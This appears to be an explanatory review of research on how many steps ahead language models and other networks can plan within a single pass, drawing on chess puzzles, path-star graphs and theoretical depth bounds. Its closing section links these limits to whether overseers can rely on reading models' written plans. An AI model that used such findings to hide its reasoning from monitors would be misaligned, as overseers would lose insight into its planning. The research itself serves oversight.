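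Many policy networks give the same answer every time they see the same position. For these, the tester can vary the puzzle without changing its solution, for example by renaming the nodes of a graph or swapping the colours on a chessboard. The image model of Razlighi and colleagues starts from random noise, so its answers vary even on the same board. A single run found the right move for 56.0% of puzzles, and at least one of eight runs found it for 85.4%. That second figure lies between the 99.9% expected if every puzzle had the same chance of being solved on each run and the 56% expected if each puzzle were either always or never solved.

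Even so, repeated runs only show how errors are spread over the puzzles. A network that searches might fail on the same crowded positions every time, and one that relies on patterns might find a mate with White to move but miss the same mate with Black to move.

Another approach is to test the networks on unfamiliar puzzles. When Razlighi and colleagues compared their image model with copying, they also sorted the puzzles by how many squares differed from the nearest training position. When at most four squares differed, the model was right 61.9% of the time and copying 52.9%. When 13 to 16 squares differed, the model was still right 50.4% of the time, while copying fell to 8.7%. The model could still be relying on smaller patterns, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns, that appear in otherwise very different positions.

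They also removed or moved single pieces. The image model kept its original move on 82.3% of the boards where that move was still best and on 35.3% of the boards where a different move had become best. For copying, the figures were 36.2% and 32.1%. The model clearly responds to the change, but the altered piece might complete or break a pattern that the model can recognise without following any moves.

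Ideally, the tester would change only the far end of the puzzle. In the earlier path-star graph, the centre is 4, the target is 5 and the branches are 4–9–1–6 and 4–2–7–5. If nodes 5 and 6 swap places, the right answer changes from 2 to 9, but every link within two steps of the centre stays the same. A network that gets both versions right over many such pairs with random labels must be using information from three steps away. Chess offers no equally clean test, because moving a piece also changes the position one ply ahead.

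### What each bound assumes

A tester who treats success at depth d as a lower bound on the horizon has to assume that the network has no shortcut, including an evaluation good enough to make the right move look best after a shallower search. Comparisons with simple rules and with copying can rule out particular shortcuts, but never all of them. Tang trained a 25-million-parameter language model only on chess positions and their best moves. It outscored ChessGPT, a chess-trained model with 3 billion parameters, on mates in one to three, and Tang attributes such scores largely to pattern-matching. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found 81.7% of the moves, while one trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games found 2.2%. That gap is consistent with pattern-matching but doesn't prove it, because the first version had 244 times as many training positions and a network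 trained only on best moves could still learn to look ahead.

The upper bound needs more assumptions, and the first is that the network reliably plays legal moves. The version of Tang's model trained on engine games gave a legal move in only 28.3% of positions, so most of its failures were illegal moves, unrelated to the number of moves to mate.

The network must also be able to read the puzzle and answer in the required form. Tang tested two general language models and found that adding the length of the mate to the prompt raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA but lowered it from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama. A tester who tried only one prompt could easily mistake a formatting problem for a lack of lookahead.

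The network must also have had enough training. On Razlighi and colleagues' forked corridors, a model trained only on first moves did no better than chance when the deciding wall was five or more cells away. After eight times as many training steps on the same maps, it solved every test fork, with walls up to twelve cells away. An upper bound of five cells, though correct for the first model, would have been wrong for the same architecture after more training.

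Finally, the puzzle must not offer more options than the network can handle. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch perfectly solved graphs of depth three with two to five branches. With ten branches, it never even learned to name a neighbour of the centre. A tester who tried only ten branches would have concluded that it couldn't look three steps ahead.

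## Path-star graphs and the effect of training

Path-star graphs give the clearest evidence that a network's estimated horizon depends on its training, because researchers have trained very similar networks on the same graphs in many different ways. The only decision is which branch to take from the centre, and nothing nearby marks the right one.

A solver can find the first node in two ways. It can follow the branches outwards until one reaches the target, which may mean visiting all 40 nodes if there are ten branches of four. Or it can start at the target and follow the links back, which never involves a choice. In the earlier example, with branches 4–9–1–6 and 4–2–7–5, tracing back from 5 leads to 7 and then to 2. Tracing back along a branch of m nodes takes m − 1 lookups, however many other branches there are.

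Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted a task this easy so that they could attribute a failure to the training method rather than the puzzle's difficulty.

### Why next-token training ends in guessing

They trained three networks: a 12-layer transformer that started from random weights, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a recurrent design. Each experiment used 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested the network on new graphs of the same shape. The networks learned nearly all their training sets perfectly. On new graphs with two branches of four nodes, they found the right path 48.5% to 49.8% of the time. With five branches they managed 19% to 20%, and with ten branches 8% to 10%. All of these scores are close to 1/k, the score for guessing a branch. (Most papers on this task count the centre as part of each branch. The lengths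 given here leave it out, so their five-node branches have m = 4.)

The explanation starts with how language models learn. During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the correct tokens before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. This is called teacher forcing. For the path 4, 2, 7, 5, it produces three exercises:

- Given the graph, the target and 4, predict 2.
- Given the same and 4, 2, predict 7.
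- Given the same and 4, 2, 7, predict 5.

To predict 7, the model only has to find the link that starts with 2 and copy its other end. It can predict 5 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. On a branch of 19 nodes, the model can copy 18 of them this way.

Once the model has learned to copy, only the first node still provides a training signal, and that node is very hard to learn by itself. The model has to chain several lookups correctly, and one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a guess. Suppose a network could use any of ten lookup rules at each of four steps. Only one of the 10,000 combinations would work, and the training signal wouldn't favour the ones that came close. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge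 an exception for networks already biased towards repeating one rule. Every step in a path-star graph uses the same rule, so such a network would have only ten possibilities to try.

Their tests support the first part of this explanation. When they gave a trained model a random neighbour of the centre, it followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not the branch led to the target. Given the correct first node, the 12-layer transformer completed branches as long as 39 nodes with few mistakes, so its failures don't come from errors that build up along the path.

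They then changed either what GPT-2 Large had to predict or the input it received while predicting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs.

| Graph | Standard training | First node only | Placeholders | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 4 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 branches of 19 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 branches of 4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
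| 10 branches of 4 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 branches of 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

A model trained on the first node alone could not copy, yet it still guessed. Copying therefore does its damage indirectly, because a model that predicts the later nodes by copying doesn't learn from them what could have helped it predict the first one.

In the placeholder version, a meaningless token replaces each correct earlier node, so the model has to work out every node from the graph and the target. It learned the nodes nearest the target first and then worked back towards the centre. At test time it also saw only placeholders, so it had to find the first node in a single pass. On five branches of four nodes, this change in training raised GPT-2 Large's score from 19% to 99%. But GPT-2 Large failed completely on the two graphs marked zero in the table, and the 12-layer transformer succeeded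 only with two branches of four nodes.

Reversing the path worked in almost every case, but it barely tests lookahead. A model that writes 5, 7, 2, 4 makes one lookup per node. By the time it reaches the node next to the centre, it has already written everything it needs, so the written path serves the same purpose as written reasoning.

### Frydenlund's diagnosis

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a six-layer transformer, 2 million training graphs and 11 runs per setting, and no run succeeded. Frydenlund then shuffled only the order of the branches, keeping the links of each branch together and in order. Every run succeeded with two branches, but only one did with five. When the target also came before the graph in the input, every run succeeded with up to five branches.

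This apparent fix may work only because the network found a shortcut. Frydenlund (2025) points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the answer now sits a fixed number of places before the target in the list, so a network can find it by counting back, without following any links.

The 2025 paper therefore went back to shuffling every link. It argues that standard training gives the network too much help, a problem it calls supervision adulteration. Tracing a branch of four nodes means tracing three and then making one more lookup, so a network could learn long traces by first practising short ones. Standard training never requires short traces, because the network needs the full-length trace for the first node and can copy every other node.

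Frydenlund tried several ways to bring the shorter traces back:

- Hide or replace some of the correct earlier nodes. If 2 is hidden, the network can still predict 7 by tracing back one link from 5.
- Make the network rank all the remaining nodes of the path at each step, so that it can't stop at the next one.
- Pick the target from anywhere along the branch during training, and use only end nodes in the test.
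- Mix branches of different lengths in training.
- Train on specially built trees and test on path-star graphs.

Each change let ordinary transformers learn the task on at least some small graphs. Without any of them, the network failed on a graph of nine nodes, even after 100 million fresh examples. The network can still copy when the target is moved or the lengths are mixed, so copying can't be the whole cause of the failure.

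None of these methods kept working as the graphs grew. Success also varied from run to run. When Frydenlund moved the target but otherwise kept Bachmann and Nagarajan's original conditions, the model learned the task in 3 of 20 runs. Another group had tried the same change and reported that it didn't work, which could easily happen with only a few runs.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task is hard because it needs planning. In one experiment, networks had to write out the first and last node of every branch before giving the path. They learned which nodes came first and which came last but couldn't match each first node to its last node, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. This matching involves no choice between branches, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing a branch together from shuffled links.

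This matters less than it might seem for a test of horizon, since a solver looks ahead in this graph by following links. But it does show that depth alone doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is. In a standard language model, each position in the input can use only earlier positions. Standard training succeeded on some graphs when the links of each branch appeared in order, even though links from other branches were mixed in. The required depth was the same as before, and only the order of the list had changed.

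### Training on a mix of depths

Saparov and colleagues avoided teacher forcing by asking only for the next node, and they let every position in the input draw on every other. Their transformer was tiny, with six layers and a hidden state of 16 numbers, but they trained it on 883 million fresh graphs of up to 41 nodes. They trained separate copies on random graphs, which mostly have a lookahead L of 1 or 2; on path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches; and on their balanced set of purpose-built graphs, in which every value of L is equally common. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on new balanced graphs.

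| Training graphs | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Path-star | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

A tester who saw only the network trained on random graphs would put its horizon at four. The same architecture, trained on balanced graphs, looks at least 20 steps ahead. (The rise from 26% to 49% in the top row is probably luck. At L = 20, a graph of 41 nodes has room for only two branches, so a guess is right half the time.)

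The network trained on path-star graphs had a different weakness. It was almost perfect on balanced graphs at L = 20 but scored only 65% on random graphs, most of which require looking only one or two steps ahead. These failures must come from the unfamiliar shape of the graphs, because the network could look much further ahead on balanced graphs.

Frydenlund attributes the success of Saparov and colleagues to the variety of their graphs, which provides the shorter traces that Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs lacked. This explanation fits the other results, but the two studies also differ in the number of training graphs and in whether a position can use information from later positions.

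Saparov and colleagues looked inside their networks for the algorithm mentioned earlier, which extends paths from every node at once. In the network trained on the full balanced set, they found it in at least 92% of examples at every depth they checked. But they also found it in 88% of depth-five examples in the network trained on random graphs, which solved only 26% of those puzzles. A network can apparently trace the path and still fail to pick the right node, unless their method of detecting the algorithm gives false positives.

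Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs whose maximum size ranged from 8 to 50 nodes, with 14 runs for each size and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters showed no clear relation between model size and the amount of training needed. Networks that wrote out their search steps also had more trouble with larger graphs.

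They conclude that standard training won't produce robust search in transformers, but they leave open whether much larger models or a curriculum of gradually harder puzzles would. Xu and colleagues' models reached depth eight only after training at depth five, which suggests that a curriculum can help.

### Objectives that reach beyond the next node

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept the same graphs but changed what the network learns to predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, they added a small second network during training. It receives the transformer's internal state at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the transformer's state at the next position. The small network doesn't receive the list of links, so it can predict the transformer's state at node 2 only if the state at the centre already contains information about what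 follows 2. The second network isn't needed after training, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer.

With Bachmann and Nagarajan's original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels, this method solved close to 100% of new graphs in all three shapes that Teoh and colleagues tried: two branches of nine nodes, five branches of four nodes, and seven branches of six nodes. In their comparison, the belief state transformer, an earlier design that uses one encoder to read a sequence forwards and another to read it backwards, solved the first two shapes but began to fail on the third. Its developers had reported better results, but they had used only 50 labels and generated fresh graphs throughout training. Teoh and colleagues also had an advantage, because they matched the number of steps to predict to the length of the branches, which kept the target within range.

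In multi-token prediction, extra outputs learn to predict tokens further ahead, but the model does not use them when it generates an answer. DeepSeek-V3 was trained in a similar way. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on path-star graphs with two branches of four nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many graphs they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 graphs.

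They also worked out mathematically how this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer, on graphs with two branches of two nodes. Suppose the branches are 4–9–6 and 4–2–5, and the input ends with the target, 5, followed by the centre, 4. The trained network finds the answer in two steps:

1. The first layer copies the preceding token into certain positions. The final position receives the target, 5. The position of 5 in the link 2–5 receives 2.
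2. The second layer looks for 5 in the list of links and reads off the 2 stored there.

The extra output makes the first step easy to learn. It reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the token after next, which is the target. The target is always the second-to-last token of the input, so the first layer soon learns to copy from the previous position. With next-token training alone, the first layer learns only through a second layer that is still untrained and averages over all positions. The answer, 2, is never in the second-to-last position, so training pushes the first layer away from the required copying step.

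The proof covers a single backward lookup, on the branch length that Xu and colleagues did not test. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on five branches of four nodes. They also tested graphs that fork at every step, where copying from the previous node doesn't work. Next-token training improved with more data on these graphs, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Like Frydenlund's results, this suggests that preventing the copying is only part of the benefit of multi-token prediction.

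### Filling in the path from the far end

A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over several passes, in any order. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion models with ordinary left-to-right models built on the same 12-block transformer. The diffusion models needed far fewer training graphs, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. These models filled in the path from the target back to the centre, so each new node took one lookup.

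Further tests showed that this backward order accounts for the advantage. When left-to-right models had to write the path in reverse, they learned about as quickly as the diffusion models. When both kinds of model had to predict only the first node, the diffusion models lost their advantage. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found an efficient shortcut rather than learned to look ahead.

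They also varied how many nodes a diffusion model filled in per pass, on graphs with two branches of 19 nodes. With one or two nodes per pass, it got more than 99% of the nodes right. With four it got 76% right, and with eight it got 36% right overall and about 4% right in the middle of the path. A single pass of this model therefore covers only about two links reliably, although the model can produce a path of 19 nodes almost without error over many passes.

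The backward order isn't always available or easy to learn. When the model had to finish the first half of the path before starting the second, it filled in the first half forwards. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* that training standard masked diffusion models on this task was unstable, with large differences between runs.

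Trainin and colleagues also got ordinary next-token training to work by using up to 50 million fresh graphs and training the model to predict the list of links as well as the path. In most of the graph shapes they tried, the model then found more than 95% of the paths. When trained on the same number of graphs without the list as a target, it failed. It isn't yet clear why predicting the list helps so much.

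These models learned in two jumps. They first learned to follow single links, at about the point where the diffusion models had finished learning the task. Their accuracy then stayed flat for a long time before jumping again to nearly perfect. A tester who stopped during the flat period would have concluded that the model had a horizon of zero, since nothing beyond the centre's own links affected its first choice. The 1/k scores therefore describe particular training runs and don't put an upper bound on what a transformer can learn to do in a single pass. The maximum reach of a pass with a given number of layers is a separate question.

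The horizon that can be inferred from a correct path depends on the order in which the network filled in the nodes. GPT-2 Large, trained with placeholders, chose the first of four nodes before writing any of the others. The target's position four steps away affected that choice, so the network's horizon on these graphs was at least four, even if it traced the path backwards from the target. A diffusion model that has already filled in the later nodes needs only one link to choose the first, so even a correct path of 19 nodes is consistent with a horizon of one.

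Even GPT-2 Large's result of four is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because tracing a single chain back from a known end doesn't require comparing alternatives, whereas a chess player has to compare moves without being told the final position. A stricter test would use graphs that fork in both directions. Trainin and colleagues built such a graph by joining two path-star graphs at a middle node, so that the path met a fork near each end. But the input named the middle node, and the diffusion model started there and worked outwards one link at a time. The balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues make this kind of shortcut harder, because they fork in both directions and the network has to name the next node in a single pass.

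## How many steps a single pass can cover

A transformer processes its input in layers. In each layer, every position can look up information held at other positions and add it to its own. A single pass goes through each layer once, so the number of layers limits how many lookups can happen in sequence. The number of steps along a path that one pass can cover also depends on how many steps each lookup spans.

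Suppose a network starts at A and has to find the end of a chain of nine nodes, A to I. The simplest method follows one link per layer. The network reaches B after the first layer, C after the second and I after the eighth, so L layers cover L steps.

A faster method joins stretches of the path:

1. In the first layer, every node records the node one link ahead. A records B, B records C, and so on.
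2. In the second layer, every node looks up the node it has recorded and copies that node's record. A looks up B and finds C, and E looks up F and finds G. Every record now points two links ahead.
3. In the third layer, A looks up C and finds E, while E looks up G and finds I. The records point four links ahead.
4. In the fourth layer, A looks up E and finds I.

The reach doubles with each layer after the first, so L layers cover 2^(L − 1) steps, and ten layers cover 512 steps instead of ten. But the network has to keep a separate record for every node, because A's last lookup only works if E's record already contains I. The slower method only needs a record of how far it has got from A.

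### What theorists have proved

Several groups have proved that transformers can double their reach in this way. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses a lookup task on strings of letters. The network starts at the last letter. In each hop, it finds the most recent earlier copy of its current letter and moves to the letter after that copy. In the string baebcabebdea, the first hop leads from the final *a* to the *b* in seventh place, and the second leads from there to the *c* in fifth place.

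"Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth" proves that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, even if each position can see only earlier positions, as in most language models. It also proves that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k unless the network is very wide. The second proof relies on a widely accepted conjecture about how many rounds of messages a group of computers needs to tell one ring of nodes from two rings half the size.

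Trained networks came close to the formula. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of problems requiring 0 to 16 hops. Transformers with four layers handled up to four hops, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved a similar result for a transformer that explores a graph one node at a time and backs out of dead ends. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a fixed number of steps. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can look ahead 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps. The proof uses a network in which every position can attend to every other and whose width grows with the number of nodes. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce a two-layer version, but its first layer is fixed and it doesn't look ahead.

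In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the task is to decide whether any path connects two nodes. Each doubling of the path length covered takes two layers. The first checks, for every three nodes i, k and j, whether known paths lead from i to k and from k to j. The second records a connection from i to j if the check succeeded for any k. The construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 nodes, and an idealised form of attention that gives weight only to the best matches.

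Some networks can more than double their reach with each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified transformer that receives the graph as a complete table of which nodes are linked. In each layer, a node can find any other node whose mapped surroundings overlap with its own and copy all of that node's information. This triples the reach, so L layers cover 3^L steps. The paper also proved that any such network with no negative weights fails on some graph whose longest shortest path is 3^L + 1.

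These constructions need very different numbers of layers to cover eight steps:

| Construction | Layers for eight steps | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One link per layer | 8 | None beyond a single lookup per layer |
| Sanford and colleagues | 5 | Letter lookup; positions see only earlier ones |
| Ma and Sojoudi | 6 | Every position sees every other |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | 26 | Nine nodes; 729 blank tokens |
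| Ye and colleagues | 2 | Simplified network; complete table of links |

Limits on what a pass can do are harder to prove. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer can't reliably apply one function to the result of another if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends this to deeper networks in which each position attends only to earlier ones. It proves that L layers can't apply L functions in sequence unless the network's width grows with the length of the input, while L + 1 layers can.

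This result depends on how the task is set up, so it doesn't prove that such networks can cover only one step per layer in general. The input lists the functions before the query, and almost every step needs its own part of the query. The positions that hold the functions have no access to the query, so they can't combine steps in advance. A path-star graph doesn't have this obstacle, because its links alone determine where each branch leads.

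The theorem also doesn't cover networks of realistic size. It applies only when the product of the number of attention heads, their width, and the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), for a network with L layers and an input of n tokens. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, and any usable network exceeds it thousands of times over.

### When training misses what the layers allow

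A network with enough layers for a task may still learn a method that fails on some inputs. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The transformers marked every connection correctly in almost all new graphs of the same kind, but almost never did so in graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest path in these chains has nine links, and two layers of the simplified network can cover a path of that length.

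Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training graphs with paths too long for the network. The network can't get the right answer on such graphs by following links, so training rewards the cruder rule of predicting a connection between any two nodes that each have many links. When they trained only on graphs with paths short enough for the network, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned to follow paths. Including puzzles that are too deep for a network in its training set can therefore make it worse at puzzles it could otherwise have learned to solve.

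The six-layer networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on a mix of depths learned to join stretches of path. In one of their illustrations, a node's position already stores the fact that node 3 is reachable from node 1. The network reads from node 3's position that node 5 is reachable from node 3, and combines the two facts to record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. Their networks also handled a lookahead of 20, which six layers can't cover at one link per layer, even if the search works inwards from both ends.

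### Training at a single depth

Xu and colleagues tested what a model learns without training on easier puzzles. They trained each copy of the model on path-star graphs with a single depth and number of branches. They started at depth three and tried the next depth only if the model passed.

Their small transformer had eight layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. They also fine-tuned five pretrained language models, four from the Qwen family and GPT-4o. The table gives the number of branch settings, out of five, in which each model learned the task.

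| Model | Training graphs per setting | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Going from a transformer with 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps to what a single pass could cover. The larger models handled many branches better. All five learned puzzles of depth three with ten branches, which the small transformer never did.

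The small transformer failed at depth four even though it had enough layers. Tracing a four-node branch back from the target takes three lookups, which fit within eight layers even if each layer follows only one link. Versions with 16 or 32 layers also failed, as did wider versions and versions with more attention heads. Some of these changes reduced performance. With eight heads, the network no longer learned depth three with five branches.

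The learning curves show that the small transformer first learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to chance. At depth three, accuracy then jumped to almost 100%. At depth four, it stayed at chance while the network memorised its training graphs. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages, and all their failures occurred in the second.

Xu and colleagues call the greatest depth a model can learn this way its discovery ceiling. Individual results suggest that luck affected the ceilings. At depth five, GPT-4o learned the task with two, three, five and ten branches but not with four. Qwen 3-8B learned depth four with every number of branches except two, the smallest. A fixed limit on the number of steps wouldn't produce these gaps. Xu and colleagues report one score per setting, so it's unclear how often a second run would have gone differently.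 Frydenlund's results on similar graphs varied a lot between runs.

The amount of training might also matter. GPT-4o saw only 100 graphs in each setting, because fine-tuning it is expensive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit, but they think this unlikely, because the models went from near-perfect scores to guessing within a single step and because more data didn't raise the open models' limits. But an abrupt change is weak evidence, because the models that Trainin and colleagues trained on up to 50 million graphs also spent a long time at chance before most of them learned the task.

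Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested it with instructions alone and with three solved examples in the prompt. These are its skill scores, averaged over the five numbers of branches:

| Prompt | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Three examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Under the pass rule, GPT-5.4 reached depth five without examples and depth seven with them, and it failed at depth eight in both cases. Even without examples, it did clearly better than guessing at depth six, as calculated earlier. Its skill declined gradually, whereas the fine-tuned models dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in one step. We would expect a gradual decline from a model that has a method but applies it less reliably to longer branches. An abrupt drop seems more likely to mean that training never found the method.

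### Carrying out a method after learning it

To test how far a learned method extends, Xu and colleagues took each model trained at the hardest setting it had mastered and tested it at depths three to ten without further training. The models were almost perfect at every depth up to the one they had trained on, and most kept working beyond it. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at depth five, beat chance up to depth eight, but the same model never beat chance when trained directly at depth six.

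The paper's account has two small inconsistencies. It also describes direct training at depths seven and eight as a failure, but it gives scores for direct training only up to depth six. And the abstract puts the limit of generalization at eight steps, while the results section reports that GPT-4o beat chance at four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.

Learning a method and carrying it out have different limits. A network that starts training at depth six has to get every lookup right before its answers improve at all, while one that can already trace five links only has to repeat the same lookup to trace a sixth.

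Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that the gap between what a transformer can compute and what it can practically learn can be very large. In their task, the network repeatedly rearranges N items, alternating between k rearrangements given in the input and k others that it has to learn from examples. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this. But if all the examples involve the full k steps, the amount of data or computing time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with k. (The proof covers methods that learn from averages over many examples, which are a common mathematical model of neural network training.) If the training data also includes shorter examples, the data and computing time needed grow only as a power of k and N, whether the shorter examples come first or all lengths are mixed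 together.

This is very close to what Xu and colleagues saw, but the theorem doesn't directly explain their results. In the theorem's task, the network has to discover a different hidden rearrangement for each step. A path-star graph has no hidden rearrangements and needs the same lookup every time, so it should be easier to learn. GPT-4o was also pretrained and managed depth four before any fine-tuning, so its training at depth five may have extended a method it already had.

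### Signs of tracing backwards

Xu and colleagues also examined how the small transformer solved the task. Attention weights determine how much information a position takes from each of the others. For the position that produces the answer, the researchers measured what share of the attention on links went to those between the target and the centre. This share is 1/k if the network spreads its attention evenly over k branches.

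The share was close to 1/k in every setting the network had failed to learn. With three or more branches, it was well above 1/k in the settings the network had learned. With four or five branches, the order of the lookups was also visible, as early layers attended to the target and later layers attended to links closer and closer to the centre.

With two branches, the share was about half, even though the network had learned the task at depth three. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one branch outwards and chose the other if the first didn't end at the target. This would spread attention over both branches.

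The pattern fits the method of following one link at a time but is indirect evidence for it. The paper does not report changing the attention to see whether the answer changed. The measurements also cover attention only from the final position, so they would have missed any stretches that other positions had already joined.

Qwen 2.5-7B's errors beyond its training depth support the same conclusion, since nearly all of them were nodes on the correct branch. Models that had never got past guessing made no such errors. Larger models made proportionally fewer of them, perhaps because they learn several methods at once, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

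The printed definition of these errors probably contains a misprint, because it uses the number of branches where the length of a branch would make sense. If their program contains the same mistake, it would have counted some nodes on wrong branches as being on the right one.

### Writing the path down

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to work out the whole path in one pass. Xu and colleagues trained the same models to write the branch backwards from the target, ending with the answer. All the language models learned this within about 20 training updates, even at depth 20, where their average skill was 0.99 or higher. The small transformer also solved most settings at depth 20 but failed with ten branches.

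As with the reversed paths described earlier, each pass has to find only one link. Theoretical results are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues proved that one layer is enough for their task if the model writes out each of the L steps. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model has to write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very wide.

Xu and colleagues then taught the small transformer to solve the puzzles without writing out the path. They first trained it to write the whole backward path, then removed the first node from the required output, then the second, and so on until only the final answer was left. With two branches, the network then solved depths four, five and six almost perfectly in a single pass, whereas the same architecture had failed at depth four when trained on answers alone. At depth seven it got every puzzle wrong, and with three or more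 branches it still reached only depth three.

This result separates discovery from execution more clearly than the tests at greater depths do. The architecture could always carry out six steps, but it lacked a way to learn them. The result also shows that the method doesn't remove every limit, since adding a third branch brought the network back down to depth three.

### Long written reasoning on deep graphs

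Even models that write out long reasoning before they answer fail on large enough graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, along with two ordinary language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. On NLGraph's hard set, where the lookaheads are short, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and R1 96% of the time.

On the DeepRD graphs, every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero as lookahead increased. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped steeply at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when the start had more branches. The larger model o3 was tested on only a few settings because of its cost. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of those with more.

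They also turned the graphs into logic problems made of sentences such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy collapsed at a much smaller lookahead, typically 16 to 32. It levelled off near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the scores expected from guessing.

R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits and tended to write less as the graphs got deeper, so running out of space doesn't explain the collapse. A limited horizon doesn't explain all of it either, because accuracy also fell quickly on long chains, though the models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the links of a chain in order instead of shuffling them, all the models were almost perfect.

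The main difficulty therefore seems to be finding the next link in a long, disordered list many times in a row. A model has to find the next link correctly about 99.65% of the time to complete half of all 200-link chains. Rameshkumar and colleagues found the expected kind of mistake when they read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 it had overlooked a link partway along, and in five it had missed one of the two links from the start. After that, it usually explored the wrong branch correctly.

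These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the depths at which they collapsed may not be the limits of current models. The comparison between chains and branching graphs is more useful, because it can be repeated with any model. If a model fails on a branching graph but not on a chain that needs an equally long answer, the length of the answer can't be the reason.

### What follows for monitoring

Xu and colleagues conclude that if similar limits hold for other tasks, models may have to write long plans down, where overseers can read them, or learn them from explicit teaching. They say their results don't show that deeper silent planning is impossible.

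Xu and colleagues' main caveat is that path-star graphs are unusually symmetrical and give no credit for a partly correct method. In proofs or computer programs, partial progress is often visible and simple rules of thumb can help, so training might find longer methods in those tasks than it does in path-star graphs. But Xu and colleagues also argue that if models can't discover a method in such a simple task, this reveals something basic about how they learn. Both points have some merit, because the task is easy to carry out once learned but gives very little help to a model that is still learning it.

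The fixed training depth is another reason for caution. A language model's ordinary training data contains problems of many lengths, and the theorem on easy-to-hard data and the networks of Saparov and colleagues suggest that such a mixture makes long methods much easier to learn. Xu and colleagues reply that companies don't typically train their leading models with the special techniques known to extend silent reasoning. That is a fair point, but mixing easy and hard problems in the training data requires no special technique.

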